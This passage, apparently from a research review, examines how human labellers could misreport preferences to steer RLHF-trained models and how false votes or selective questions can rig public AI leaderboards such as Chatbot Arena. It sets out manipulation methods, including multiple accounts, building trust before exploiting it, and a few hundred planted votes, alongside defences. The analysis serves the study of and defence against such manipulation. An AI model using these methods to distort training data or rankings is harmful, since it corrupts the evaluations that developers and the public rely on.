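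3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Since each labeller has a range, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score every way the model could behave by the least favourable medians in that range, and choose the behaviour with the best score. This is the pessimistic part, and it guards against relying on poorly estimated weights.

The median protects against exaggeration because it depends on the order of the reports and not on how extreme they are. Suppose five labellers want a weight of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 on some feature, on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean and the median are both 0.50. If the last labeller reports 1, the mean rises to 0.54 and the median stays at 0.50. If the first also lies and reports −1, the mean falls to 0.30 and the median stays at 0.50. The last labeller can shift the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which moves it further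 from the 0.8 she wants.

In this theory, small changes in a weight often make no difference to the final model. The model supplies as much of a feature as it can if the median weight is positive and as little as it can if the median is negative, so a lie matters only if it changes the median's sign. Suppose five labellers have weights of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the last labeller reports 1 instead of 0.3, the median stays at −0.1, but the mean rises from −0.02 to 0.12, so a model that used the mean would switch from supplying as little of the feature as it can to supplying as much as it can.

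The method is only approximately strategyproof, because the company has to estimate weights from a limited number of noisy labels. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a labeller can gain by lying, and the most the group can lose compared with the best possible model, are about

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss to the group} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

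where d is the number of features, n the number of labels from each person and k the number of labellers. The two κ terms are larger when a labeller's pairs reveal little about the features that matter. For the gain from lying, her pairs have to be informative about every way the model might behave, because a lie could push it anywhere.

Quadrupling the number of labels per person halves the possible gain from lying. The group's loss is harder to control because it also grows with k, the number of labellers. If the company doubles the number of labellers, each must give four times as many labels to keep the second term the same, so the total rises eightfold. The method is therefore much better suited to a small panel whose members each label thousands of pairs than to a public site where most people vote a few times. A reward model may also use thousands of features, and the bounds mean little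 until the number of labels per person (n) is well above the number of features (d).

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also proposes a rule that only limits what people can gain by lying. A group does best to report its first choice honestly but may still gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

### Where the median goes wrong

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their method approaches the best possible model as labellers and labels increase. In their proof, they assume that the median is close to the mean when there are many labellers, but this is not true of lopsided preferences. Suppose 70% of people mildly dislike citations in answers, with a weight of −0.1, and 30% badly need them, with a weight of 0.9. The mean is 0.2, so citing sources is better for the group as a whole. The median is −0.1 however many people the company asks, so the model leaves sources out. Average satisfaction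 is then −0.2 instead of 0.2. Following a randomly chosen labeller for each answer would give −0.08, because the minority would get its way 30% of the time.

With several features, the median can produce a model that nobody wants. Suppose the model can supply between −1 and 1 of each of three features. Each of three labellers badly needs a different feature, with a weight of 1, and slightly dislikes the other two, with weights of −0.1. The median weight is −0.1 for every feature, so the model supplies as little as possible of all three. This gives every labeller a utility of −0.8, when supplying as much as possible of all three would have given them 0.8.

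The protection against lying also depends on the company being able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. Suppose thoroughness and length always rise together. Ana gives thoroughness a weight of 0.3 and doesn't care about length. Two other labellers give thoroughness −0.2 and 0.6, and both give length −0.4. The medians are 0.3 and −0.4, which add up to −0.1, so the model writes short, shallow answers. If Ana reports 0.6 for thoroughness, the total becomes 0.2 and she gets the long, thorough answers she prefers.

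A strategyproof method protects against a person who lies, but not against one who controls several accounts. In the example with five labellers, if the one who wants 0.8 reports 1 and does the same from two extra accounts, the median rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With four extra accounts, it reaches 1.

### Learning whom to trust

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, take a different approach, in which labellers earn influence by being right. In each round, which might last a week, labellers report how likely it is that one answer is better than another. The company trains on a weighted average of their reports, releases the model and learns from customers which answers really were better. It then multiplies each labeller's weight by

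$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{her average squared error}),$$

where α controls how fast weights change.

A labeller who believes the chance is p and reports q expects a squared error of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when she reports p. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a scoring rule with the same mathematics, and many people in their experiment moved their reports towards 50%, so real labellers might do the same.

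Hao and Duan measure success by regret, which is the company's total squared error minus that of the best single labeller in hindsight. If the company weights everyone equally, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, so the company's average error may stay above the best labeller's however many rounds it runs. Under their rule, regret grows only with √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds doubles total regret and halves the average per round.

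With five labellers and 100 rounds, the formula sets α at about 0.12. A labeller with an average squared error of 0.1 keeps 98.8% of her weight each round, and one with an error of 0.3 keeps 96.4%. After 100 rounds, or about two years at one round a week, the first has nearly 12 times the weight of the second.

The median does badly in this model because labellers want influence for its own sake. A labeller has influence only when her report is the median, so everyone tries to guess where it will fall, and their reports can settle on any number. Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result because their labellers care about how the trained model behaves. That seems closer to the motive of someone who wants to promote a product. Such a person could defeat Hao and Duan's rule by reporting honestly for months to build up influence, then using it on the few questions that mattered to her.

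The rule also depends on customers revealing the right answer. This is plausible for code that either works or fails. On questions of taste, the rule shifts weight from labellers who speak for a minority to the labeller who best predicts the average customer. Hao and Duan tested the rule only with randomly generated preferences and outcomes, so their simulations confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about how people would respond.

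### False votes on public rankings

Unpaid voting is also open to manipulation. An unpaid voter has no pay to lose by misreporting, and a high place on a well-known ranking brings developers publicity, customers and investment. A thousand votes at a minute each take about 17 hours, or $250 of labour at $15 an hour, which a developer could easily consider worth paying.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied how many false votes it would take to raise a model's rank. They warned Arena about the problem in September 2024 and, to avoid interfering with the real site, ran their simulations on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. A few hundred false votes were enough to move a model up. One model rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by only one. In a smaller simulation meant to be closer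 to real conditions, models rose three to five places on average.

A few votes can matter because many models have nearly equal scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) looked for the most influential votes in existing data. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. The researchers chose those two votes with full knowledge of the data, so two arbitrary false votes would not necessarily have the same effect. MT-bench, which uses expert judges and 80 carefully written questions, was much less sensitive, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements.

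False votes change a new model's score more than an established one's. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard, and usually has more. If a model wins half of its 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, 100 additional false votes in its favour raise its score by about 32 points. If it had 50,000 votes, the same 100 false votes would raise its score by less than one point.

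The defences that Min and colleagues tried helped, but none was sufficient. Suspending accounts with repetitive voting patterns removed about 80% of the gain from the crudest kind of rigging. Statistical checks for unusual voters also worked at first, but a simulated attacker who adapted could avoid most of them. Discarding votes that contradicted the established ranking reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven, but it also discards honest votes from people with unusual tastes and makes it harder for an underrated model to rise.

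Making each vote more expensive is probably more useful. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated that roughly a thousand votes could shift the rankings on an unprotected site, and its researchers worked with Arena's developers to add bot protection, rate limits on voting, and logins. A deposit would raise the cost further, but not by much compared with what a developer might gain. If each vote required a $5 deposit and the site caught half of the false ones, an attacker casting a thousand would lose $2,500. The deposit would also drive away many honest volunteers.

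*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, suggests that rankings can be manipulated even without false votes. It used about 100,000 real votes on 55 models to simulate manipulation through votes, the choice of questions and the entry of extra models. Each method could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes. Someone who asks only the kinds of question that a favoured model handles well can vote honestly and still distort the ranking. Paying for honest labels would not prevent that, so a site would have to control which questions count and how much each one counts.

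### Claims and confirmed cases

Simulations show that labellers could steer a model by misreporting, but there is much less evidence that people have done it. Some people certainly have a motive, and not only developers. Mousterou (2025) noted that Polymarket was using Arena's leaderboard to settle bets on which company would have the top model at the end of January 2025. Anyone who held such a bet could also vote on Arena for free and so influence the leaderboard.

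At least one person has publicly claimed to have made thousands of dollars on bets like these by casting automated votes on Arena. Arena responded that it had defences against such attacks but apparently did not say whether they had caught these votes, so the claim is unconfirmed. The ranking might also have moved the same way without the votes. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a developer casting false votes for its own model. The private testing that Singh and colleagues documented gave developers an advantage without anyone misreporting a preference.

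The evidence that people misreport to steer decisions is firmer outside AI, as in the Indian experiment on cash grants. Small payments helped there, which fits the condition above, since most people had only a modest interest in whether a friend got a grant. A company that collects labels from strangers may not know which of them have something to gain, or how much.
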